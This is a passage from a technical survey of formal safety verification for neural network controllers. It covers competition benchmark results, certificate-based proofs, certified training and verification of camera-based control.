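The table gives computing times in seconds for a selection of benchmarks. It includes only proofs that the requirement holds, and it leaves out immrax, which has results for fewer benchmarks and models the loop differently.

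| Benchmark | State variables | Commands | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 50 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Turning a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 8 | 11 | 7 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | undecided | no result | undecided |
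| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 227, smaller starting set | undecided | no result |

When the tools succeed, they usually take seconds, so a manufacturer could easily repeat such a proof for every software release. But the set of solved problems has hardly changed. Sasaki and colleagues report that the four tools' verdicts are essentially the same as in 2025. The main change is that JuliaReach became faster after its developers rewrote its underlying libraries. Its time on the double pendulum, for example, fell from 40 minutes to 14. A year earlier, Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, also found results comparable to the previous edition's, with slight gains in speed. The 2025 edition had a fifth tool, NNV, and the same twelve benchmarks, which already dated from 2024.

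The times also leave out human work. The CORA team fine-tuned its settings for every benchmark, and the JuliaReach team chose error tolerances, polynomial orders and sometimes a pattern of cuts for each problem. A hospital robot's developer might have to do some of this again whenever a new controller behaves differently from the last. Training also affects how hard a controller is to verify. On a navigation benchmark with a standard and a robust controller, the robust one was much easier to verify.

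Whether the controller in one benchmark meets its requirement depends on how the modeller treats time. The benchmark is a single pendulum whose controller has to keep the angle within a given range between half a second and one second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the requirement for a pendulum that moves continuously and receives a new command every 0.05 seconds. The immrax team assumed that the command changes continuously too, and found a run that violates the requirement. Akinwande and colleagues kept the 0.05-second commands but replaced the continuous motion with 0.05-second time steps, and in that version the requirement is also false. These results are all correct, but they are about three slightly different models, and a developer has to know which of them resembles the machine.

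### The quadrotor

The quadrotor benchmark models a drone with four rotors. It has twelve state variables: three each for position, velocity, the angles at which the drone tilts and turns, and how fast those angles change. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons sends a command every tenth of a second. The network has to bring the drone to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres within five seconds and keep it there.

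The drone's six position and velocity variables can each start anywhere within ±0.4. The other six variables start at exactly zero, so the proof covers only a drone that starts perfectly level and not rotating. A real drone is always tilted a little, and to allow for this, a proof would have to cover a range of starting values for those variables too.

CORA proved the requirement in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the six ranges into 8, 8, 8, 2, 1 and 1 parts, making 1,024 boxes, and took 3,466 seconds. JuliaReach could not determine whether the controller met the requirement, although simulations suggested that it did. JuliaReach succeeded when the six variables started within ±0.004, a range a hundred times narrower in each variable, which reduces the starting set to a trillionth of its original volume.

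Depending on the precision, verification therefore took 33 seconds, took an hour or gave no answer, on a problem with fewer than 200 hidden neurons. The proof is still a considerable achievement, given that Verisig 2.0 failed on a similar quadrotor at the fourth step.

As an illustration, suppose a developer wants the six free variables to range over ±4 instead of ±0.4 and covers this larger set with boxes of the original size. Assume also that each box takes as long to verify as the first. Ten boxes along each of six variables make 10⁶ boxes, which would take the server about one year at 33 seconds each, or about 110 years at 3,466 seconds each. Each further variable cut into ten slices multiplies the total by ten, so if all six angles and rotation rates also needed ten slices, the one year would become a million years.

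Cutting each of n variables into k slices gives kⁿ boxes. This growth is separate from the exponential growth described in the previous section, which came from the number of undecided neurons, and it would remain even if the network were trivial.

The assumption that all boxes take equally long to verify could be wrong in either direction. Some would be much harder than the original. In others the requirement would be false, and finding one run that violates it can be quick. For example, a drone that starts four metres too low and is sinking fast may not reach its altitude within five seconds. A good tool also doesn't divide every variable's range equally. CROWN-Reach, for example, left two of the six ranges whole. The boxes are also independent, so a thousand servers would finish the one-year job in about nine hours.

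However, more hardware does not change the exponential growth of the work with the number of variables. At ten slices per variable, a thousand times as many servers can handle only three more variables, and the next three need a thousand times as many again. A visitor walking near the corridor robot adds at least four variables, two for position and two for velocity, which multiplies the work by at least ten thousand if each needs ten slices.

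### Docking and CartPole

Few variables do not guarantee an easy proof. The docking benchmark has only four: the position and velocity of a small spacecraft relative to another one in the same plane. Its equations of motion are linear, and the controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Yet no tool in the 2026 competition proved its requirement, which is a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer:

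speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance

Sasaki and colleagues blame this formula. Speed and distance are both square roots of sums of squares, so the boundary between safe and unsafe states is curved, unlike in the other eleven benchmarks. But the formula can't be the whole explanation. The CORA team reports that the reachable set explodes over the 40 seconds while the simulated runs appear stable, and that would probably prevent verification of a simpler requirement too.

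The starting set also leaves almost no room for error. In its worst corner, the spacecraft is 70 metres away along each axis and moving at 0.28 metres a second along each. Its total distance is then 99 metres and its speed is 0.396 metres a second, while the speed limit at that distance is 0.403. An enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2% therefore reaches the unsafe states. JuliaReach did prove the requirement for starting velocities of up to 0.14 metres a second along each axis. The highest starting speed is then 0.198 metres a second, which is below the limit at any distance.

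The later paper *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses the benchmark's equations of motion in a case study. But it pairs them with a new controller, a classical linear rule with a neural network added as a correction, so the original problem remains open.

CartPole has four variables as well. A cart must balance a pole by moving back and forth. Between 8 and 10 seconds, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its rate of turning must all stay within ±0.001. The controller sends a command every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis takes 500 rounds, ten times as many as for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency makes the enclosures too loose. If an enclosure grew by a net 1% in each round, it would be 1.6 times as wide after 50 rounds and 145 times as wide after 500, but CartPole's enclosures must be very narrow at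 the end to meet the requirement.

CROWN-Reach left CartPole undecided. CORA's proof covers a starting set with each range cut to 40% of its original length, which leaves about 2.6% of the volume. At ten commands a second, the corridor robot would reach 500 rounds after fifty seconds, well before the end of a typical delivery.

### What newer methods change

The newest tools mainly try to reduce the computation and the number of boxes needed. CLIPPER treats the controller and the plant as one computation graph and applies branch and bound to the whole graph on a graphics processor. It starts with simple boxes, which discard the links between one time step and the next. Where those are too loose, it switches to linear bounds written in terms of the starting state, like the formula 0.9·gap + 0.1 for the parked bed. Akinwande and colleagues tested it on discrete-time versions of the competition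 problems. It proved six of the eight requirements that hold there, one more than CORA. The unicycle took 79 seconds, compared with more than an hour for an earlier solver that uses the same kind of enclosure for the plant. Neither CLIPPER nor any of the five tools they compared it with solved the quadrotor or the docking problem in this form, so CORA's 33-second proof does not carry over to discrete time.

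*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* reduces the computation Taylor models need by allowing only linear or nearly quadratic polynomials. In the linear version, a model of twelve variables needs a 12-by-12 table of coefficients, twelve constants and twelve intervals. Graphics processors handle such fixed tables well. The intervals have to cover everything the missing terms would have described, so this method may need more boxes but much less computation for each.

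Entesari and Fazlyab instead use more terms, for networks built from smooth functions rather than ReLU. The controllers in both the quadrotor and docking benchmarks are networks of this kind. Earlier methods for such networks used at most second-order information, meaning slopes and curvature, and theirs also uses higher orders to tighten the bounds. Tighter bounds help with the first step of each round but do little for an analysis that loses most of its precision on the plant.

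Evans and Armellin (2026), in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*, use a method that chooses automatically where to cut the set of starting states. They put the trained network inside a spacecraft's equations of motion and approximate the resulting motion with high-order polynomials. Where a polynomial is not accurate enough over its part of the starting set, the method splits that part and fits new ones. It therefore makes many cuts where the motion bends sharply and may make none where it is nearly straight. The resulting polynomials map starting states to the outcome at a chosen event, and the method bounds that outcome on each piece.

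This could take much less computation than a uniform grid like the one in the quadrotor arithmetic, particularly if the motion is nonlinear in only a few variables. If it is nonlinear in all twelve, the method has to split the range of every variable. The guarantee also depends on the difference between the polynomial and the true motion. A rigorous bound on the polynomial doesn't cover that difference, so Taylor models also include an interval that bounds it.

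Tests of newer methods sometimes vary the size of the network more than that of the plant. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), for example, tries controllers with half as many, equally many and twice as many neurons as the competition's, on plants with four to six state variables. Such a test shows whether a method can handle larger controllers. Testing how it handles the exponential growth that comes with more state variables would require keeping the controller fixed and adding variables to the plant.

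## Proofs without a time limit, and controllers trained to be provable

The quadrotor proof in the previous section covers five seconds of flight, and no benchmark that Sasaki and colleagues describe lasts longer than 40 seconds. A hospital robot that makes ten decisions a second would make 288,000 in an eight-hour shift, and reachability analysis would have to follow each one in turn.

A five-second proof can be repeated to cover a longer run only if the machine always ends the five seconds in one of the states the proof allowed at the start. The quadrotor starts within 0.4 metres of altitude zero and ends near one metre, so its proof can't be repeated. The robot that approached a parked bed starts between 1.5 and 2.5 metres from the bed and is about one metre away five seconds later, so its proof can't be repeated either.

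We can fix this for that robot by changing the starting set to all gaps from 1 to 2.5 metres. Each step changes the gap to 0.9·gap + 0.1, so after one step the gap lies between 1 and 2.35 metres. That range is inside the starting set, so the gap stays in the set at every later step too. Control engineers call such a set forward invariant. Plain interval analysis needed 117 slices to prove five seconds of this motion, but checking a single step now covers the whole shift, provided that the robot continues to behave like the model.

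A certificate is a function of the state that picks out a forward invariant set.

### A certificate for braking

The parked-bed robot could change its speed instantly. Suppose instead that the network commands an acceleration a, anywhere from −1 (full braking) to 0.5 metres a second squared, and that the robot never reverses. Let d be the gap to the bed and v the speed. The robot needs v²/2 metres to stop, so define

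h(d, v) = d − 0.5 − v²/2

This is the distance that would remain, beyond the required half metre, if the robot braked fully from now on. A function h is a barrier certificate if it meets three conditions:

1. h(x) ≥ 0 for every starting state x in X₀.
2. Every state with h(x) ≥ 0 is safe.
3. If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(f(x, π(x), w)) ≥ 0 for every disturbance w in W.

The first condition starts the robot in the set where h ≥ 0, the second makes that set safe, and the third keeps the robot there at every later step. Our h meets the second condition because h ≥ 0 means d is at least 0.5 + v²/2.

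For the third, suppose that the robot covers s metres during a step. The gap shrinks by s, and v²/2 changes by a·s, so

new h = h − (1 + a)·s

Under full braking, a = −1 and h stays the same. If the robot holds its speed, h falls by the distance it travels. The third condition therefore requires the network's command a to satisfy (1 + a)·s ≤ h whenever h ≥ 0.

At 1.5 metres a second with a gap of 2 metres, h is 0.375. Holding that speed lowers h by 0.15 per step, so after two steps h is 0.075 and the network has to brake at about half strength or harder. If a verifier proves that the network obeys the rule in every state with h ≥ 0, the robot keeps its distance indefinitely, and the verifier only has to examine one pass through the network. The result also covers the time between steps, because the gap only shrinks and so is smallest at the end of each step.

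The robot in the first section that began to brake 0.8 metres from the bed had h = −0.825. Its network braked correctly in that state, but by then no network could have stopped the robot in time.

Disturbances make the certified set smaller. If a wet floor cuts full braking to 0.8 metres per second squared, h falls even while the robot brakes as hard as it can, and the third condition fails. Replacing v²/2 with v²/1.6 makes the certificate valid again, but it raises the smallest gap in the certified set at 1.5 metres per second from 1.63 to 1.91 metres. A robot certified for wet floors therefore has to begin braking 28 centimetres earlier on dry floors too.

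In their 2026 tutorial on the verifier α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues give the corresponding condition for continuous time. The rate of change of h must be at least −αh for some positive α, so h may fall quickly while it is large but can't fall at all once it reaches zero.

### Proving that a machine settles

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the machine is from the state x* where it should settle. Write g(x) for the state that follows x. In discrete time the conditions are:

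- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1

For the parked-bed robot, V = |gap − 1| works with κ = 0.1, because each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the target. After 50 steps, about half a percent of the original distance is left.

Settling doesn't by itself imply safety. The set where V is at most 1.5 includes a gap of 2.5 metres and one of −0.5 metres, which is inside the bed. The barrier certificate h = gap − 1 rules out the negative gap because h, like V, shrinks to nine tenths of its value at each step and never becomes negative.

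Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN check boxes of states, but the set that a Lyapunov function picks out usually has a curved edge. Li and colleagues therefore fix a box B and a level ρ, and ask the verifier to show that every x in B meets at least one of two conditions: V(x) ≥ ρ, which puts x outside the certified set, or V shrinks as required and the next state is still in B. A state in the certified set then leads to another state in B with V below ρ, so the set is forward invariant. Without the requirement to stay in B, the machine could move to states where nobody has checked V. The certified set is part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the machine eventually settles.

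The tutorial also allows for disturbances that increase V by at most ν at each step. At the edge of the set, V shrinks by at least κρ before the disturbance acts, so the machine stays inside if ν is at most κρ. For the parked-bed robot with ρ = 1.5, that permits pushes of up to 15 centimetres per step. However, each disturbance variable is another input the verifier has to cover.

With a certificate, the computation needed for verification therefore no longer depends on the length of the run. It still grows with the number of state variables, because the verifier has to cut B into smaller boxes, and each added variable multiplies the number of boxes.

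### Propose, search, retrain

We found h for the braking robot by hand. For most machines the certificate is a second trained network, and researchers often train it together with the controller. The standard procedure is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Train a controller and a candidate certificate on sample states.
2. Search for states that violate a condition, usually by following gradients.
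3. Add those states to the training data and train both networks again.
4. When the search stops finding violations, ask a verifier to prove the conditions for the whole set. If the proof fails, go back to training.

A counterexample doesn't show whether the certificate or the controller is at fault, so training has to adjust both networks. Suppose the candidate certificate for the braking robot were d − 0.5 − v/2. At 1.5 metres a second and a gap of 1.25 metres it equals zero, and after one step of full braking it is about −0.1. No controller could do better, so the certificate has to change. With the correct h, a controller that holds 1.5 metres a second at a gap of 1.7 metres also produces a counterexample, but there the controller has to change because it should have braked.

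The loop also needs a good starting point. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) report that counterexamples otherwise accumulate faster than training can remove them. They add an earlier stage based on a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that is 0 at the target and approaches 1 exactly at the edge of the true region of attraction. As the certificate network learns to approximate this function, its values give a running estimate of the region, and the algorithm draws training states from both inside and outside that estimate. Random sampling would rarely produce this mixture. For a cart balancing a pole, for example, the region they found filled less than 1% of the training domain. The algorithm also enlarges the domain during training to include the farthest states that simulated runs pass through before settling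 at the target.

The resulting regions of attraction had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Verification with an extended α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal, a general-purpose solver for nonlinear formulas, although the comparison includes only systems that the researchers could formally verify. The proofs also leave out a small region around the target, because a trained certificate isn't exactly zero there. The machine provably enters that region and stays there, which is enough for most purposes.

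*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar loop to safety. A Hamilton-Jacobi value function describes, for each state, the worst moment in the machine's future if it acts as well as it can. The braking certificate h is one, since it gives the smallest margin the robot will ever have under full braking. Older methods compute value functions on a grid of states, which becomes impractical with many variables. Neural approximations avoid the grid but come without a proof.

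Yang and colleagues train in three stages: ordinary pre-training, training against adversarial examples, and training guided by a verifier. They add techniques for finding counterexamples faster, enlarging the safe region and speeding up the verifier. Their benchmark, Cersyve-9, contains nine common safe-control tasks, and they obtained a verified value function for each. Certificates of this kind are still small, and those in the network verification competition have at most six inputs.

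### Training on the verifier's own bounds

Training on counterexamples stops when the search no longer finds any, but the proof may still be hard. For example, the two-neuron function r from the section on single networks never exceeds 0.5, but its linear bound was 0.75. If the limit is 0.6, the search finds no counterexample, so training does not change r, and the verifier has to split the input range because the linear bound is above the limit.

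Certified training puts the verifier's bound into the training loss. For r the loss would be 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15, and gradient descent would keep changing the weights until the bound fell below 0.6. Gradient descent can do this because the bound is computed from the weights by ordinary arithmetic, so a program can calculate how each weight affects it.

A single bound over every state of a robot would be far too loose to learn from. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) divide the region of interest into boxes. The loss penalises every box whose bound allows a violation, and any violation that a search finds. After each pass through the data, the program halves each box it can't yet verify, cutting along the variable that lowers the loss most. The final verification starts from these boxes instead of from scratch. The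 loss also rewards a large certified region. Without this term, training could make V high everywhere, and the conditions would hold for a set containing almost no states.

The largest system they tested is a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. Its six state variables are its two position coordinates, its tilt, and the rates at which those three change. The table compares their results with those of the best earlier controller, which its developers had trained on counterexamples.

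| What the controller receives | Verification, counterexample training | Verification, certified training | Certified region |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full state | 1.1 hours | 49 seconds | 16 times larger |
| Sensor outputs only | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 164 times larger |

The second row is closer to a real robot because the proof also covers errors in estimating the robot's state from sensors. Volume ratios make differences look larger than they are, since in six dimensions a region with 16 times the volume is only about 1.6 times as wide along each variable. The speed-up probably also depends on the exact setting, because the 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues gives a factor of only five for certified training on the 2D quadrotor.

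### Two controllers for the same task

The navigation benchmark in the 2026 ARCH competition compares a controller trained to be provable with an ordinary one, whereas the comparisons above were all between provable controllers. A simulated robot has to drive around a square obstacle and be in a goal region after exactly six seconds. The robot has four state variables. Its starting position can be anywhere in a square 0.2 units wide, and its heading and speed start at exactly zero.

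Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The designers trained one with standard reinforcement learning, which updates the weights from individual states. For the other, they replaced each state with a set of nearby states and updated the weights from the whole set. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes such a method and reports that controllers trained on individual adversarial inputs improved only against the kind of attack used in their training.

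Sasaki and colleagues report these times, with the number of boxes where a tool cut the starting set evenly:

| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s (640 boxes) | 22 s (25 boxes) |
| JuliaReach | not proved | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result | 33 s (225 boxes) |

Training for provability made the proof 181 times faster with CORA and 6 times faster with CROWN-Reach, and JuliaReach produced a proof only for the controller trained this way. Network size can't explain these differences. However, the evidence comes from only one pair of controllers on one short task, and immrax models the loop differently from the other tools.

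A controller's label doesn't guarantee that it meets its requirement either. The same competition includes a double-pendulum controller named "more robust", but CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found runs that violate its requirement. That requirement is stricter than the one for the "less robust" controller, so these results don't show which controller is better.

### Reusing a proof that engineers already have

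For some machines nobody needs to train a certificate, because control engineers have already worked out which actions are safe. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, start from a control envelope, which is a rule that lists the permitted actions in each state, together with a proof that any controller obeying it keeps the machine safe for unlimited time. The braking example has the same form, with the rule (1 + a)·s ≤ h applying wherever h ≥ 0. The paper's introductory example is a car that must not hit the car in front.

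The envelope's proof is written in differential dynamic logic, a language for reasoning about programs that control physical motion, and a theorem prover checks it. The method then needs to check only whether the network chooses a permitted action in every state of the invariant set. If it does, the safety proof also covers the network.

Ordinary network verifiers can't handle this question directly because they accept only linear constraints, and braking distances involve squares. The researchers' tool, N3V, encloses each curved constraint between straight lines and passes the resulting linear questions to an existing verifier. When that verifier reports a violation, N3V checks the original curved constraint exactly, which is feasible because the network is a single linear formula throughout the region in question. N3V also splits up the logic efficiently. For the aircraft networks below,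 it needed about 19,000 separate questions, while naive rewriting could have produced 39 trillion.

The aircraft networks advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks, one for each previous piece of advice, with 270 neurons each. They assumed the other aircraft stays level, and covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, climb and descent rates of up to 100 feet a second, and encounters between 6 and 40 seconds away. N3V proved two networks safe on a laptop processor, in 21 and 17 minutes.

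The other six were unsafe. N3V took between 2 and 83 minutes to find the first counterexample for each, and about four to five and a half hours per network to list every unsafe region. The lists have between 5,259 and 49,428 entries. In one case the network reverses its earlier advice to climb, and a near-collision follows six seconds later. The two successful proofs don't cover the advice "clear of conflict", and when the researchers let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found counterexamples for those two networks as well.

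The ARCH competition includes a time-limited version of this problem with smaller networks. Its tools take less than half a second, but the proof covers only ten pieces of advice and a four-foot range of starting height differences. Minutes or hours are reasonable for a proof that has no time limit and covers nearly the whole range of encounters with a level aircraft.

The method depends on someone having already proved an envelope. Such proofs exist for following a car and avoiding an aircraft, but not for helping a patient out of bed.

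### Are provable controllers worse, or just small?

Certified training can make a controller worse. In the example above, multiplying r by 0.8 would lower its bound to the limit of 0.6. But r's true maximum of 0.5 was already within the limit, and the scaling would reduce it to 0.4. If r were a speed, the robot would be a fifth slower just to make the proof easier.

Loose bounds and cautious certificates cause this drawback, not provability itself. The exact braking certificate forbids only commands after which the robot could no longer stop in time, and a good controller would avoid those anyway. Larger certified regions therefore count as evidence against the objection. Li and colleagues' 2025 results suggest that earlier certified regions were small mainly because of how researchers chose the training data. The navigation pair shows that a network can become much easier to verify without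 becoming smaller or failing its task.

A region of attraction measures where a controller works, not how quickly or smoothly it works. Sasaki and colleagues don't report which navigation controller drives better. An unverified controller may also outperform a verified one partly by luck. Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship through gusts of wind. It performed very well on average, but their tool proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space because rare gusts could make it fail. A fair comparison would measure speed and comfort among controllers that all meet the safety requirement, and none of these papers does that.

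The complaint about size is stronger. Teuber and colleagues noted in 2024 that related proofs without a time limit hadn't gone beyond 30 neurons in similar settings, so reaching 270 was a real advance. But the transformers that leading robot policies use are far larger. The 2026 tutorial by Li and colleagues explains that α,β-CROWN can represent a transformer, but the tutorial's worked examples have one or two state variables.

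The number of state variables is probably the harder limit. Shi and colleagues observe that work on provably stable controllers commonly concerns systems with few inputs. Better training reduces the number of boxes, sometimes by a large factor, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of variables. The braking robot has two variables and a planar quadrotor has six, so a developer can expect proofs for machines described by about that many, but a controller that works from camera images receives thousands of numbers at every step.

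## Camera input and very large networks

Suppose the corridor robot's supplier replaces the laser scanner with a camera. Verification becomes harder partly because the network now receives thousands of numbers instead of nine. The verifier also needs a description of the inputs that can occur. For the laser, we can derive one from geometry. If a bed stands two metres ahead, the forward beam reads two metres, give or take the scanner's error. For the camera, we would need a formula describing every image in which a bed stands two metres ahead, and nobody has one.

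Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of "all images with a car that is 5 meters ahead". This phrase doesn't define a set that a solver can search, because the image also depends on the car's appearance, the weather and whatever else is on the road. Allowing every possible image doesn't help, because the robot might then receive a picture of an empty corridor while it faces a bed, and only a controller that never moves would be safe.

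Researchers have mostly proved a property that is easier to state, that a network's output stays nearly the same when every pixel of one known image changes slightly. Such a proof covers only close copies of that image. If a nurse in the picture takes half a step to the left, the pixels at her edge change from dark coat to white wall, which is far more than a tolerance of a few percent. Even ten thousand such proofs, each for a different photograph, would probably not cover the images a robot records in a corridor tomorrow.

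### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to generate the controller's input images. The controller steers a small aircraft along a runway in a flight simulator, using pictures from a wing camera shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The aircraft's state has two variables, its distance from the centre line and its heading.

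The image generator receives those two variables and two further numbers, which stand for anything else that changes the view, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from recorded ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network misclassifies as recorded. Feeding the generator's image into the controller gives a single network with four inputs, which ordinary verifiers can handle. The set of images the generator can draw for three metres left of centre then replaces the undefined set of all images from that position.

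The standard generator was too complex for most verification tools, so the researchers trained a simpler one, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it. They cut the states into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering command in each. If the aircraft starts on the runway and points within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it provably reaches a region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably can't turn in time anyway.

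If the generator draws images that the camera would never send, the verifier may report false violations. It is worse if the generator can't draw images that the camera does send, because the proof then doesn't cover them. Katz and colleagues looked for such gaps by computing how far each training image is from the nearest image the generator can draw. The check found one generator that seemed to draw only the stretches between the dashes of the centre line. But the training images all came from the same 200 metres of runway, so the check can't show what is missing in rain or at dusk.

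Whoever does the proof also decides how much variation it covers. Katz and colleagues narrowed the range of the two extra numbers from ±1 to ±0.8 after noticing that the generator drew flawed images near the limits. Cai and colleagues used a generator with four such numbers and let each vary by only ±0.01. If training drew them from a standard normal distribution, as is usual, all four would fall inside that range in about four of every billion random draws.

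### The braking car

Cai and colleagues studied a car that has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The car starts up to 60 metres away, travelling at up to 30 metres a second, and receives a command twenty times a second. They divided the range of distances and speeds into 100 × 100 cells and, after each step of the analysis, rounded the reachable set up to whole cells.

With this rounding, the researchers couldn't prove a single cell safe. A car moving at 0.3 metres a second covers 1.5 centimetres between commands, but a cell is 60 centimetres long. The analysis counts any overlap with the next cell as the whole cell, so it allows the car to advance 60 centimetres per step, as if it were travelling at 12 metres a second. When the researchers joined three steps into one large network and rounded only the result, they proved 2,669 cells safe. Simulations found failures in 3,463 cells,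 and 3,868 remained unresolved. Halving the number of commands per second cut the unresolved share from 38.7% to 7.4%, though the controller failed in slightly more cells.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (September 2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled every cell at twenty commands a second, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failing run in each of the other 3,464. Most of the proofs came from combining forward and backward analysis. The job took 1,043 hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, with about 880 of them spent on the last fifth of the cells.

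A third of the cells fail, but most of these failures would occur with any controller. Full braking slows this car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. In about 32% of the starting states, no controller could stop it in time.

Akinwande and colleagues also built a different kind of generator for the colour version of the problem. Its extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, each with a stated range, so a reader of the proof can see which conditions it covers. It has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the earlier colour generator, and its images match recorded ones better. After 550 processor-hours, the researchers had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Nearly all of the remaining 1,825 were still unanalysed, and the researchers estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 processor-hours.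 A hundred processors could do that in a day and a half, which is feasible for a major release. However, the car has only two state variables, and all the images come from a driving simulator. The researchers acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a real camera.

### Replacing perception with a table of errors

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) analyses an experimental Boeing system for the same taxiing task without modelling the images themselves. The system's network has 24 layers and reads colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. The researchers ran it on 11,108 labelled images and counted its mistakes. The aircraft pointed straight along the taxiway in 7,035 of the images, and the network classified 4,748 of these as "straight", 2,139 as "left" and 148 as "right".

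These counts become probabilities of 67.5%, 30.4% and 2.1%. In the model, an aircraft that points straight receives one of the three reports at random with those probabilities, and the controller acts on it. The reported position works the same way. A program called PRISM then follows every possible sequence of reports and adds up the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far. Checking thirty steps took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. A network a thousand times larger would take no longer to check, because the model contains only the network's table of errors.

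In the published model, an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight has about a 27% chance of making a needless right turn, mostly because the network reports "left". Once it points right, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again, which takes it past the permitted angle. Multiplying these gives a failure probability of about 1% after two steps. This figure reflects both the quality of the network and the crudeness of the model, which has only three headings.

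The model draws errors independently at each step, whereas real errors persist. When the aircraft pointed right, the network's output was "left" for 10.7% of the images. Two such errors in a row have a probability of about 1.1% if they are independent, but if low sun causes both, the probability could be close to 10.7%. The table also has to come from images that represent the conditions of use, and Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that those conditions never change. The table is also an estimate from limited data. They computed confidence limits that account for this, but could cover only four steps within two hours.

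Later work addresses some of these assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate error model for each environmental condition, so that errors in low sun are no longer averaged with errors in other conditions. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a check of whether the computed guarantee still holds where the system is deployed.

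### Proving safety for every error up to a bound

We can also keep the images out of the proof by assuming a limit on the perception error. Take the braking robot from the previous section, whose certificate is h = d − 0.5 − v²/2. Suppose a camera estimates the gap d to within 0.2 metres. If the controller subtracts 0.2 from every estimate before applying the braking rule, the gap it uses is never larger than the real one, and the original proof still works. The robot then brakes 20 centimetres earlier when the estimate is exact, and up to 40 centimetres earlier when it is too low. The verifier needs one extra input for the error, however large the vision network is.

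Such an assumption is called a perception contract. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it as a function M that gives, for each true state, a set of permitted estimates. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: in every state and environment considered, the real perception system's estimate lies in M.
- Correctness: the machine meets its requirement whenever all the estimates lie in M.

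A verifier can check the second condition by proof, using the reachability methods from earlier sections. The first concerns the real camera and the real world, so researchers estimate it from samples. Li, Yang and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft landing by camera, with six state variables, and a drone flying through gates, with twelve. If the proof fails, their algorithm narrows the range of environments until it either completes the proof or finds a counterexample. An operator can use the resulting list of conditions to recognize dangers, such as a sun low on the horizon.

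Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) set the bound with a simple statistical argument in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. If we record 99 errors and then draw a new one from the same source, each of the 100 is equally likely to be the largest. The new error therefore has at most a 1% chance of exceeding all the recorded ones.

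A bound for a whole run is harder to obtain. To be 95% sure that the bounds hold at all 90 steps, one could allow each step a failure probability of 0.05/90, or about 0.06%. That takes at least 1,799 recorded runs, and even then the bound at each step is the largest error seen at that step. Such wide bounds make the reachable sets grow quickly. Geng and colleagues instead calibrate on whole runs and let the bound depend on the machine's position, because a camera may be more accurate in some places than in others. They tested this on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, guided by images of 400 by 600 pixels. With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21% smaller than with the best time-dependent bounds, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48.

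In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) show how much safety depends on conformance. They learned from data which true states could lie behind each estimate, and made a simulated car act as if the riskiest of those states were the true one. This prevented the violation in 33 of 45 scenarios where the original system had violated safety, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers attribute the 12 remaining failures to cases in which the learned set didn't contain the true state.

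### One failure per million frames

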